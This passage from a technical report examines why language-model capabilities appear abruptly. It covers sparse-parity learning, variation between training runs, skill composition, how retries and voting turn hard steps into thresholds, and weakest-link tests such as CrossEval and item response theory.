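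To test the solvable model, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on five sparse parity problems, with the fifth about 13 times rarer than the first. According to the formula, a rarer skill follows the same curve but takes proportionally longer, so the fifth should need about 13 times as many updates as the first. They fitted one constant to the first skill and used it to predict when the other four would appear. The predictions captured the network's S-shaped curves as training time, data or width increased.

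The solvable model has all the skills built in, though, and the fitted constant has to compensate for leaving out the work of discovering them. The model also explains jumps across network sizes differently. A network with room for N skills holds the N most frequent ones, so a rare skill appears once the network is wide enough to hold it.

### Skills that show no progress until complete

Sparse parity is hard to learn because a partly right guess doesn't improve accuracy. If the answer depends on three bits and a network has found two of them, its predictions are still no better than chance. It has to find all three together, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100.

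*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) defines a general measure of this difficulty, called the leap, for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (many small corrections, each based on a few examples). The leap is the largest jump between successive parts of the function the network has to learn, and it governs training time.

Suppose a function of 100 bits has three parts, which depend on bit 1, on bits 1 and 2, and on bits 1, 2 and 3. A learner can find these bits one at a time, choosing from 100 candidates, then 99, then 98, or 297 in all. If the function has only the third part, the learner has to search 161,700 combinations of three bits. There are roughly d^k/k! ways to choose k of d bits, so each extra bit in a leap raises the exponent by one. Gradient descent doesn't try candidates one by one, so these counts aren't training times, but they suggest why the largest leap dominates.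 If a learner has to find one bit and then three more together, the second stage accounts for over 99.9% of the candidates.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer's attention heads determine how strongly each earlier token influences the current prediction. The researchers gave a one-layer transformer 16 random bits and trained it to output 16 more, each the parity of its own three input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then fell sharply, each time because the model had learned one more output bit. They traced one drop to two attention heads that went from spreading their weight almost evenly over the input to concentrating it on the right bits.

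Biasing the attention heads towards the right bits from the start let the model learn the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The main obstacle was therefore finding the relevant bits, and computing their parity was comparatively easy. An exact 16-bit answer requires every output bit to be correct, so the model would not produce one reliably until it had learned the last bit.

The search gets harder as the number of possible patterns grows. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the same experiments, notes that learning was hardest when each output bit depended on half of the input bits, the case with the most possible patterns. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16 and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. With 32 input bits, the transformer learned the task within 10,000 updates only when each output bit depended on a single input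 bit or on all of them.

Longer inputs hindered learning even when the pattern was simple. In a second toy task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model made no progress in 10,000 updates when rows had 512 cells. When its attention was biased towards the relevant cells, it began to improve after about 100 updates, regardless of row length.

Larger networks did not always perform better. Adding attention heads lowered the final loss on both toy tasks, perhaps because each head searches for the pattern separately. On the parity task, however, adding layers either made no difference or hurt performance, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed where a one-layer model succeeded. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that uses fixed learned weights in place of attention, learned that task about ten times faster than the transformer. The scale at which a hard step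 appears therefore depends on the network's design as well as the step, so a threshold found in one model family may not apply to others.

Some digits of a product also depend on more of the input than others. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the last digit of the product depends on two of the eight input digits, the tens digit on four, the hundreds digit on six, and the digits further left on all eight. But a rough estimate from the first digits of both numbers is usually enough to get the leading digit right, so the middle digits are most likely to be the limiting steps. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone how abruptly a model would learn them.

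### A hard step inside small language models

Baherwani and colleagues found comparable jumps in Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs at each of five sizes, each starting from different random parameters, with checkpoints at most 1,000 updates apart. In one test, the model sees a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, and must supply the missing number. All ten runs learned this at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, so a jump during training can become a jump across sizes.

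In one of the 410-million-parameter models, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose quickly to about 0.6. Probability is a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved the task into the checkpoint just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. One of these heads directed attention to the previous token, and another directed it to the number to be copied. The model needed both, so even this elementary skill requires multiple parts inside the network.

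The transplant shows that the attention patterns were the only thing the model still lacked at that point in training. It doesn't show that they would be enough on their own, because the earlier checkpoint had already been through all but the last stretch of the same training. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way. They also found that different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so accuracy on a large test set would rise more gradually than the probability of a correct answer on any one example.

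### Luck between training runs

Whether a model acquires a skill can depend partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 runs for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that did well on the longer numbers and another that did badly. The share of successful runs grew with model size. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average over all runs rose more smoothly.

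Suppose a training run that learns the limiting step gets it right 90% of the time, and a run that doesn't learn it fails every time.

| Relative model size | Runs that learn the step | Average success | Success in the median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 22.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 45% | 40.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 65% | 58.5% | 90% |
| 16 | 85% | 76.5% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model per size sees only 0% or 90% at each size, and luck partly determines where the switch occurs. The average curve is smooth, but no single model follows it. The width of its transition reflects how much the runs differ, so a forecaster can't use it to judge how abruptly a model learns the step. Training several small models would give some warning, because ten runs at the smallest size would have a 40% chance of including at least one success.

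Chance differences between training runs can also make failures at different steps overlap. Suppose a task has two hard steps, and half of the runs learn each one. Half of the runs can do the whole task if the same starting points lead to both skills, but only a quarter can if learning one step is independent of learning the other.

Model size mattered as well as chance in the addition experiment. One-layer models of any width were perfect on the number lengths they had trained on but never succeeded on longer ones. Successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues regard this as the minimum capacity for the skill. The most common result improved sharply only at larger sizes, so a developer with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

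Zhao and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer. This score depends entirely on the weakest token, and the runs still fell into two groups.

More capacity can make results differ more between training runs. In another toy experiment, small networks learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to follow the wrong rule consistently.

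Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training many models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random parameters and continued training. They did this 80 times. The training data combined news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller models split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger models all scored around or above 25%.

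The difference came from the answer format. A model that doesn't reply with one of the options scores zero regardless of its other abilities, so the format acts as a limiting step. But much of this jump is only from zero to the score expected from random guessing, so it is weak evidence about how models acquire harder skills.

### Do combinations appear later than their parts?

Even if models learn single skills abruptly, combinations of skills might improve gradually. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. The paper assumes that each piece of text requires several skills, drawn at random from a very large set. It defines a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill, and competence at a combination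 as its success rate on questions about texts that require every skill in the combination.

"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" takes the known relationship between scale and loss as given and proves that if the avoidable part of the loss falls to 1/m of its earlier value, the guarantee that held for single skills holds for combinations of m skills. The avoidable loss roughly halves with each tenfold increase in scale. If a model is reasonably competent at single skills, a model ten times larger should therefore be about as competent at pairs, and one a hundred times larger at groups of four.

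Equal power-law steps follow the same pattern when the exponent a is about 0.3. With that exponent, scale would have to grow roughly 28,000-fold for the success rate on any one task to rise from 10% to 90%. Arora and Goyal therefore prefer the term "slow emergence".

Their guarantee covers most skills, but not all. One point on their curves means that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 16%. The remaining skills, up to 20%, could have much higher error rates, and a limiting step could be among them. Their definition of competence also can't identify a weak link. When a model fails on a text, the failure counts against every skill the text requires, even if the model applied all but one of them perfectly.

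Nayak and Varshney (2024) derive a sharp threshold in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*. In their theory, a model acquires an advanced skill only after it has all the prerequisite skills. It can combine two skills if they have occurred together often enough in the training data, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. More training data adds connections, and once these are dense enough in a random network of this kind, small clusters merge rather suddenly into one giant cluster. The model can then combine most pairs of skills. The two theories disagree about abruptness largely because they define success at combining skills differently.

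Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, provide some evidence from real language models. They tracked accuracy on 91 tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of these tasks, 38 combine simpler ones, such as changing "run" to "running" and then writing it in capitals. They counted a task as learned once accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in their main comparison.

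Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The timing could still be random, because luck can delay a skill without moving it past much harder ones. But the agreement dropped substantially when the researchers set each threshold relative to a model's own best score.

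In 54 of the 76 cases counted, the ability to do the combined task appeared no earlier than the ability to do each of its parts. In the other 22, it appeared before at least one of them. That would be impossible if the separate tests measured the parts exactly as the combined task uses them, because a model can't complete the whole task more often than it completes a required step. Noise may explain some of these cases. A model may also find an operation easier within a longer task than in a separate test, or it may solve the combined task in another way. A model's score on a separate test of a skill is therefore an imperfect estimate of how often it succeeds when that skill is a step in a longer task.

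Combining skills may be a hard step too. Liu and colleagues predicted a model's progress on each combined task from tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way. When they used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. They interpret this as a sign that composition itself is a bottleneck. Combinations that included reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout training, as they would if reversal were the limiting step.

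## How do retries and voting turn a hard step into a threshold?

The earlier curves of success against scale are for a model that tries each step once. Developers often let a model try several times and keep an answer that passes a test or the answer that comes up most often. This almost eliminates errors on the routine steps, so the outcome depends mainly on the hard step. A limiting step adds no steepness of its own when the model has a single try. Repeated tries make success on that step rise more steeply as models improve, so a gradual gain can become a jump. The worked examples below are new calculations unless a source is named.

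### Retries with a reliable checker

Suppose that a checker can always tell whether a step is right, and that the model may try the step up to m times. The step fails only if every try fails. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the step's success rate becomes

1 − (1 − p)^m

Suppose a model gets each of twenty steps in a task right 90% of the time, and one harder step right 5% of the time. With one try per step, it completes the task 0.6% of the time, and it gets through the twenty easier steps only 12% of the time. With ten tries per step, the chance that all ten fail on a given easier step is about one in ten billion. The hard step succeeds 40% of the time, and so does the whole task. Nearly all the remaining failures come from the hard step, so the task follows the minimum rule almost exactly.

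If a better model gets the hard step right in 20% of tries, up from 5%, success on the whole task rises from 0.6% to 2.4% with one try per step. With ten tries per step, it rises from 40% to 89%.

The checker has to work on individual steps, though. If it can only check the finished task, ten complete attempts include at least one success only 5.9% of the time, because each attempt has to get all twenty-one steps right.

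Retries also narrow the transition. With ten tries, success on a step rises from 10% to 90% while the success rate of a single try rises only from 1% to 21%. For a power-law step with an exponent of 1, going from 10% to 90% takes a 2.9-fold increase in model size with ten tries and a 22-fold increase with one. With ten tries, a model also reaches 50% at about a quarter of the size it would need with one.

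All this assumes that each try has an independent chance of success. If a model with a 5% success rate always diagnoses the same one bug in twenty and never the other nineteen, ten tries at each bug still leave the rate at 5%.

### Checkers that make mistakes

A step can fail because the model never proposes a right answer, or because the checker misses the right answer among the proposals. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats these as separate errors. More proposals help with the first, but the second requires more checking or a better checker.

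*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, uses Bayes' rule to calculate the effect of an imperfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the odds for a single try multiplied by β/α. If the model is right 5% of the time, its odds are 1 to 19. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones multiplies these odds by 19, so an accepted answer is right half the time.

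More tries make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't make the accepted answer more reliable. With ten tries, the model ends up with a right answer about 32% of the time and a wrong answer equally often. With a perfect checker, it would end up with a right answer 40% of the time. A second checker of the same quality would help much more than further tries. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, answers that passed both would be right 95% of the time.

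Checking can therefore get a model through a step that it usually gets wrong, and the chance of getting through doesn't jump when the success rate of a single try passes 50%.

### Voting without a checker

When no checker is available, a developer can sample many answers and let them vote. One rule is to keep sampling until an answer leads every other by k votes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse this rule for the case where only two answers ever come up. The lead then moves up by one with each right vote and down by one with each wrong vote until it reaches k in either direction. The right answer wins with probability

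p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, the odds that the winner is correct are the odds for a single answer raised to the power k. When a single answer is correct with probability p = 0.6, its odds are 1.5 to 1, and a required lead of 10 turns them into about 58 to 1. At p = 0.4, the same lead gives odds of about 58 to 1 against. At exactly 0.5, the odds stay even for any lead. As k grows, the curve of voting accuracy against p approaches a jump from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5.

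Suppose a task has 99 steps that each succeed with probability 0.99 and one hard step, and a better model raises the hard step's success probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Success on the hard step in one try | Whole task, no voting | Whole task, voting with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 98% |

Without voting, the improvement is modest, and the 99 routine steps still cause most failures. Voting fixes the routine steps in both models, but it makes the weaker model worse overall because its most common answer on the hard step is wrong.

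Voting with a lead of k changes the slope of a logistic step's success curve from s to ks and leaves the midpoint unchanged, so a lead of 10 makes the transition ten times narrower. The table compares the transition widths, where a is the exponent of a power-law step.

| How the model attempts the step | Width, power-law step | Width, logistic step |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 3.08/a | 4.39/s |
| Up to 10 tries, perfect checker | 1.06/a | 3.20/s |
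| Up to 100 tries, perfect checker | 0.59/a | 3.10/s |
| Voting with a lead of 3 | 1.05/a | 1.46/s |
| Voting with a lead of 10 | 0.32/a | 0.44/s |

With an exponent of 1 and a lead of 10, the success rate on a power-law step rises from 10% to 90% as models grow by just 37%. A developer whose models differ in size by a factor of two or more could easily see one model fail and the next succeed almost every time.

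Voting is a cheap remedy for many small errors and an expensive one for a hard step. A theorem in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a number of votes per step that is always enough:

(2/γ²) × ln(An/δ)

Here n is the number of steps, A is the number of possible answers at each step, δ is the acceptable chance that the whole task fails, and γ is the gap in probability between the right answer and its closest rival. For 100 steps with two possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 18 votes per step if the model answers correctly with probability 0.99, 415 if the probability is 0.6, and about 41,000 if it is 0.51. At 0.6, lengthening the task from 100 steps to a million only raises the number of votes per step from 415 to about 880, whereas halving the gap quadruples it.

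A slow vote can also be a sign of a hard step. If an answer must lead by 10 votes to win, the vote takes about 10 samples on average at a step with a success rate of 0.99, and about 48 at a step with a rate of 0.6. It also takes about 48 at a rate of 0.4, so a developer can't tell from a slow vote whether the right answer is likely to win.

### More than two answers

The threshold is at 0.5 only when there are two possible answers. With more, the right answer wins a vote over many samples if it is more likely than any single wrong answer. Voting can bring a model that is right 40% of the time close to 100% accuracy if its mistakes are spread over three other answers at 20% each, but it lowers the model's accuracy toward zero if one wrong answer has a 45% chance.

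Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, used this condition to separate easy questions from hard ones. They found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice tests often rose with the first few votes and then fell. More votes helped on the easy questions and hurt on the hard ones. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a 0.4 chance on the other half. Its accuracy is 65% with one vote, 66.2% with three and 65.4% with five, and it falls towards 50% as the number of votes grows. With enough votes, the score on a mixed test is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, so the score can still improve gradually as models grow.

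*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compares a perfect checker with three imperfect ways of choosing an answer, including majority voting. The three imperfect methods levelled off at around 100 samples. Voting levels off because a right answer that appears only once in a hundred samples can't win a majority, though a perfect checker would accept it.

Votes may also share a cause of error. If 5% of bug reports are worded so that the model usually misreads them, every vote on such a report is based on the same misleading text. Aksu shows that when a shared cause makes the wrong answer the more likely one, some failures remain however many votes are taken. In this example, voting can't raise the success rate above 95%.

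### A million moves without an error

Voting's most striking success is on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575.

Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle without error using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong. From the rest, it accepted the first answer to lead by 3 votes.

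If a move goes wrong once in a thousand tries, roughly the error rate measured for shorter answers, a model with one try per move has practically no chance of finishing. The voting formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run with a lead of 2 votes and 99.9% with a lead of 3. These figures hold only if errors are spread evenly over the moves and independent between votes. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong in both of two separate runs, which supports the assumption.

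Errors in the full run were not fully independent. Before the system discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers for that move, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk for the top one and moved disk 13 onto that peg. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, and the system counted these as separate answers, which probably helped the right answer win.

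Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single move with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long run. They gave the model the strategy, so it only had to carry it out. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, the system had to break each problem into parts itself, and it voted on the breakdown too. It solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones.

### A puzzle that voting could not solve

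In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbe (2026) found such moves in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them. A piece can slide forward into the empty cell or jump into it over one piece of the other colour. The goal is to swap the two groups, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 pieces of each colour.

They gave four models (OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking) both this puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, with the optimal strategy in the prompt. Most results are averages over 50 runs, with 25 runs for DeepSeek and for the Tower of Hanoi methods that split the solution across several calls. Making a separate call for each move worked much better than asking for the whole solution at once. It also beat letting the model make as many moves as it could before starting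 afresh from the current position. But each separate call includes only the current position, so the model can't go back and correct an earlier mistake.

To find out where the errors occurred, Pushkin and Abbe sampled o4-mini repeatedly on every move. On the Tower of Hanoi, its error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces of each colour, its error rate exceeded 50% on a few moves. GPT-5.2's error rate had similar peaks with 15 pieces of each colour.

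The table gives success rates on Checkers Jumping from the March 2026 version of the paper. Each move used a separate call, and voting required a lead of 3 votes.

| Model | Pieces of each colour | Moves | One try per move | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% |
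| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% |

If errors were spread evenly over the moves, o4-mini's 14% success rate with 11 pieces would mean it got each move right 98.6% of the time, and voting would raise its success on the whole puzzle above 99.9%. Voting raised it to only 76%. The errors were even more clearly uneven for GPT-5.2, which with voting failed every run with 15 pieces but solved 96% of runs with 16, although the larger puzzle takes 33 more moves. Certain positions in the 15-piece puzzle must have been a much bigger obstacle than the length of the solution.

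Most errors occurred when the models updated the board after choosing a move. The board is a list of letters, and o4-mini tended to drop one R from a long run of Rs, whereas GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. In 50 samples of one especially hard move, o4-mini always chose the right move but split 33 to 17 between two versions of the resulting board, so the two-answer formula fits that case well. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbe suggest numbering the checkers too, but have not tested it.

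Each move is a small weakest-link task. With 32 votes on each move, o4-mini's success at both choosing a move and updating the board was close to its success at updating the board alone.

The hard moves also differed between models. With 13 pieces, the distribution of errors across moves differed more between any two models than between separate batches of runs by the same model. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the step limiting one model will also limit the next. Pushkin and Abbe varied the size of the puzzle but did not compare models of increasing scale from one family. Their results show that voting fails when a few steps have high error rates, but not how quickly those rates fall as models grow.

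### Looking several moves ahead

A developer can sometimes get past a hard step without a better model, by changing how the model approaches it. Pushkin and Abbe's method, LEAD, first samples the next move eight times and accepts the answer if all eight match. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves in a row from the current position, and does the same from the two or three positions before it. Each of these predictions includes a version of the disputed move and counts as one vote. Sampling continues until one version leads by three votes.

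With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 100% of runs with 11 pieces of each colour, 52% with 12 and 80% with 13. GPT-5.2 solved it in 100% of runs with 13, 14 and 16 pieces of each colour, and 87% with 15.

Pushkin and Abbe's explanation is that a wrong move may lead to contradictions a few moves later that prompt the model to revise it. Starting from an earlier position also seems to help. On GPT-5.2's hardest move with 15 pieces, predictions were right 50% of the time when they started at that move, 74% when they started one move earlier, and 100% when they started two or three moves earlier. The average over the four starting points is 81%. By the two-answer formula, a lead of 3 would leave 50% unchanged but raise 81% to about 99%.

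Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy per move but raised it on the hardest moves. That is a good trade when voting can correct a few extra errors on easy moves but can't fix a move the model usually gets wrong.

The method often misses steps that the model gets wrong almost every time, because eight matching wrong answers never trigger the lookahead. Eight identical mistakes occur about 6% of the time at an error rate of 70%, but 66% of the time at 95%.

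Looking ahead also helps only if a wrong move leads to recognisably different steps from a right one. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* constructs a task without that difference. Every step offers two candidates, and the model faces the same kind of choice, with the same probabilities, after a wrong choice as after a right one, so the later steps contain no sign of the mistake.

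## Do language models fail at their weakest step or through accumulated errors?

In the checkers puzzle, a few board updates caused most of the failures. Results on more ordinary tasks are less clear-cut. Agents complete long chains of web requests about twice as often as they would if each part failed independently. When a prompt contains many instructions, the success rate falls roughly as it would if the success rates for each instruction were multiplied together, but it stays a few times higher than the exact product. Tests of planning and of paired skills suggest that one weak skill can hold back a whole task, but they don't show whether skills combine by the minimum rule or the multiplicative rule.

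The two rules make nearly the same predictions when one step has a much lower success rate than the others, so a clear test needs steps with similar success rates. It also has to measure each step as it occurs within the whole task. None of these studies fully meets both conditions. Calculations from the published figures are original to this report unless a source is named.

### Pairs of skills

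*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from 2024, all since superseded, on tasks that combine two skills, such as finding Tokyo's rainfall figures for the past ten years online and then analysing the trend. Its benchmark, CrossEval, has 1,400 prompts, with 100 for each of seven single skills (English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and work with long documents) and 100 for each of seven pairs of these skills. GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 5, guided by three example answers that human experts had rated. The researchers then converted the average grades to a scale from 1 to 100.

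They called one skill in a pair weak and the other strong if a model's scores on the two differed by more than 3 points. Of the 58 pair scores where this applied, 38 were lower than the scores on both single skills, and 20 lay between the two but nearer the weaker skill's score. When Claude did the grading instead, pair scores clustered slightly above the weaker skill's score rather than slightly below it.

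If the scores are read as success rates, these results fit neither rule. The minimum rule predicts a score equal to the weaker skill's, but most scores are lower. The other 20 are higher, which is impossible under either rule. For example, all three Llama 3.1 models scored higher on tool use combined with coding than on tool use alone.

But an average grade doesn't show how often a model succeeds. A model averages 3 if all its answers are middling, and also if half are excellent and half are useless. Averages can also hide a weakest link. Suppose an answer is only as good as its worse part. If the reasoning deserves a 5 and the code a 3 on half the prompts, and the reverse on the other half, each skill averages 4 but every answer gets a 3. So a pair score below both skill averages could still come from a weakest link within each answer, as long as the weaker part varies from prompt to prompt.

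Annotators also wrote separate prompts for most pairs of skills, and these may be harder than the prompts for either skill alone. The two pairs that involve Spanish instead use translations of the English reasoning and image prompts. Translation lowered the average score by only 1.6 points on reasoning and 0.6 points on images. On coding with long documents, which had its own prompts, every model scored lower than it did on either skill alone, averaging 8.9 points below its weaker skill.

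The Spanish pairs aren't evidence for the minimum rule, because switching to Spanish seems to cause few additional failures. They look like weakest-link tasks because reasoning or image recognition largely determines the score.

Similar scores could occur even if the stronger skill makes up for the weaker one. For example, skills at 70 and 66 average 68, but if prompts that test both are 3 points harder, the model scores 65, which is below either skill's score.

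A better test is to change one skill and see how performance on the pair changes. Zhong and colleagues tried this with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by giving it standing instructions aimed at one skill.

| Instructions for Claude 3 Haiku | Image recognition | Reasoning | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 51.0 | 56.8 | 49.9 |
| Aimed at reasoning | 50.0 | 59.7 | 46.4 |
| Aimed at images | 54.7 | 55.5 | 54.5 |

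The instructions aimed at reasoning improved the stronger skill but lowered the pair score by 3.5 points. The instructions aimed at images raised the pair score by 4.6 points. Both times, the pair score moved in the same direction as the weaker skill. If the pair score were proportional to the product of the two skills, it would have risen both times, by 3% and 5%.

The pair's score also changed more than the weaker skill's each time, which the minimum rule doesn't explain. Some of this is probably noise. If grades typically vary by one point on the five-point scale, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. Reusing the same prompts makes comparisons more precise, but a 1-point drop in image recognition could still easily be due to chance. GPT-4o had also refined the instructions over 100 rounds using results on CrossEval itself, so the gains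 may not carry over to other prompts.

The experiment covered three pairs of skills and one other model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In ten cases, one skill's score rose while the other's fell, and the pair's score moved in the same direction as the weaker skill's in nine of them. In the exception, Gemini's image recognition score rose from 56.8 to 63.0 and its reasoning score fell from 63.3 to 59.9. The lower of the two scores therefore rose by 3.1 points, but the pair's score fell by 0.1.

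### Skills inferred from right and wrong answers

A tester who sees only whether final answers are right can still look for separate skills behind them. *Item response theory*, a branch of statistics for analysing test results, assigns each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a right answer is σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the same logistic curve as before.

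Some questions call for more than one skill. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which takes knowledge of both fractions and equations. A *compensatory model* adds the abilities, so that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. With d for the difficulty of the question, its simplest form for two skills is

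P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

A *non-compensatory model* gives each skill its own difficulty and multiplies the chances of success:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The table compares two learners on one question. Their abilities have the same sum, but one learner is balanced and the other is lopsided. Both difficulties in the non-compensatory model are set to zero and d to 1.86 so that the two models agree about the balanced learner. The last column uses the lower of the two chances instead of their product.

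| Abilities | Compensatory model | Non-compensatory model | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 53% | 53% | 73% |
| 4 and −2 | 53% | 12% | 12% |

The lopsided learner distinguishes the compensatory model from the other two, but only the balanced learner distinguishes multiplication from the minimum rule. The non-compensatory model is usually described as requiring each skill to exceed its own threshold, as in *Dynamical Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (Tamano and Mochihashi, 2023). That sounds like the minimum rule, but the paper's formula is a product. Evidence for a non-compensatory model therefore counts against compensation but does not support the minimum rule.

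It can be hard even to rule out compensation, where a strong skill makes up for a weak one. Tamano and colleagues review earlier simulations that generated answers from a non-compensatory model and then fitted both a compensatory and a non-compensatory model to them. The fits were very similar, especially when people good at one skill tended to be good at the other. The compensatory model did worst on people with one strong and one weak skill, substantially underestimating the stronger one. A group of language models that improve at everything together would therefore be a poor test, because few of them would have such uneven skills.

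Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, applied these statistical models to 1,040 planning questions in eight tasks. They tested 11 language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. The language models answered directly, after written reasoning, or inside an agent program that let them keep notes in files. The researchers compared the statistical models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly a model fits. They also checked how well each one predicted answers left out of the fitting.

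| Statistical model | AIC (lower is better) | Left-out answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One skill | 21,245 | 84.7% |
| Two skills, compensatory | 23,033 | 84.7% |
| Two skills, non-compensatory | 20,978 | 86.1% |

The non-compensatory model with two skills had the lowest AIC of all the versions Huang and colleagues tried, which had up to four skills. But the compensatory model had little chance of doing better, because they gave the skills equal weight on every question. Tamano and colleagues let the weights vary by question, so that one question can depend mostly on fractions and another mostly on equations. With equal weights, the two abilities matter only through their sum, which is a single number, so the model can't describe anything that the one-skill model can't. Its AIC is higher because AIC penalizes extra parameters, and it has twice as many.

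The reported Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty for each parameter grows with the sample size, also favours the two-skill non-compensatory model. But the published values imply a sample size of 9, and with 10 or more, BIC would favour the one-skill model. The number of parameters implies about 41 combinations of model and prompting method, so 9 seems far too low.

The evidence for two skills therefore comes mostly from AIC and from predictions of left-out answers, where the gain is modest. The two-skill model correctly predicts about 14 more answers per 1,000 than the one-skill model, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the actual results is 72%, compared with 70%.

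The two skills responded differently to scale. What Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning covers immediate matters, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. It improved with model size and with written reasoning. Structural enumeration, which covers the situations a plan can ever reach and the conditions every successful plan must meet at some point, barely changed, even when models could record visited situations and dead ends in files.

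If the product formula is right, a skill that doesn't improve limits success on the whole task. The hardest task for structural enumeration was judging whether an action can ever become possible, with an average difficulty of 3.63. A model with a structural enumeration ability of 1 would pass this part 6.7% of the time. If a larger model with the same ability raised the chance of passing the operational part from 50% to 98%, success on the whole question would rise from 3.4% to 6.6%, and further gains in operational reasoning could not lift it above 6.7%. Under the minimum rule, success would be 6.7% for both models.

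Huang and colleagues compared multiplication with addition and with a single skill, but not with the minimum rule. Their data could distinguish multiplication from the minimum rule only on questions where both skills are about equally likely to fail. Their models were also fairly small, so larger models may be better at structural enumeration.

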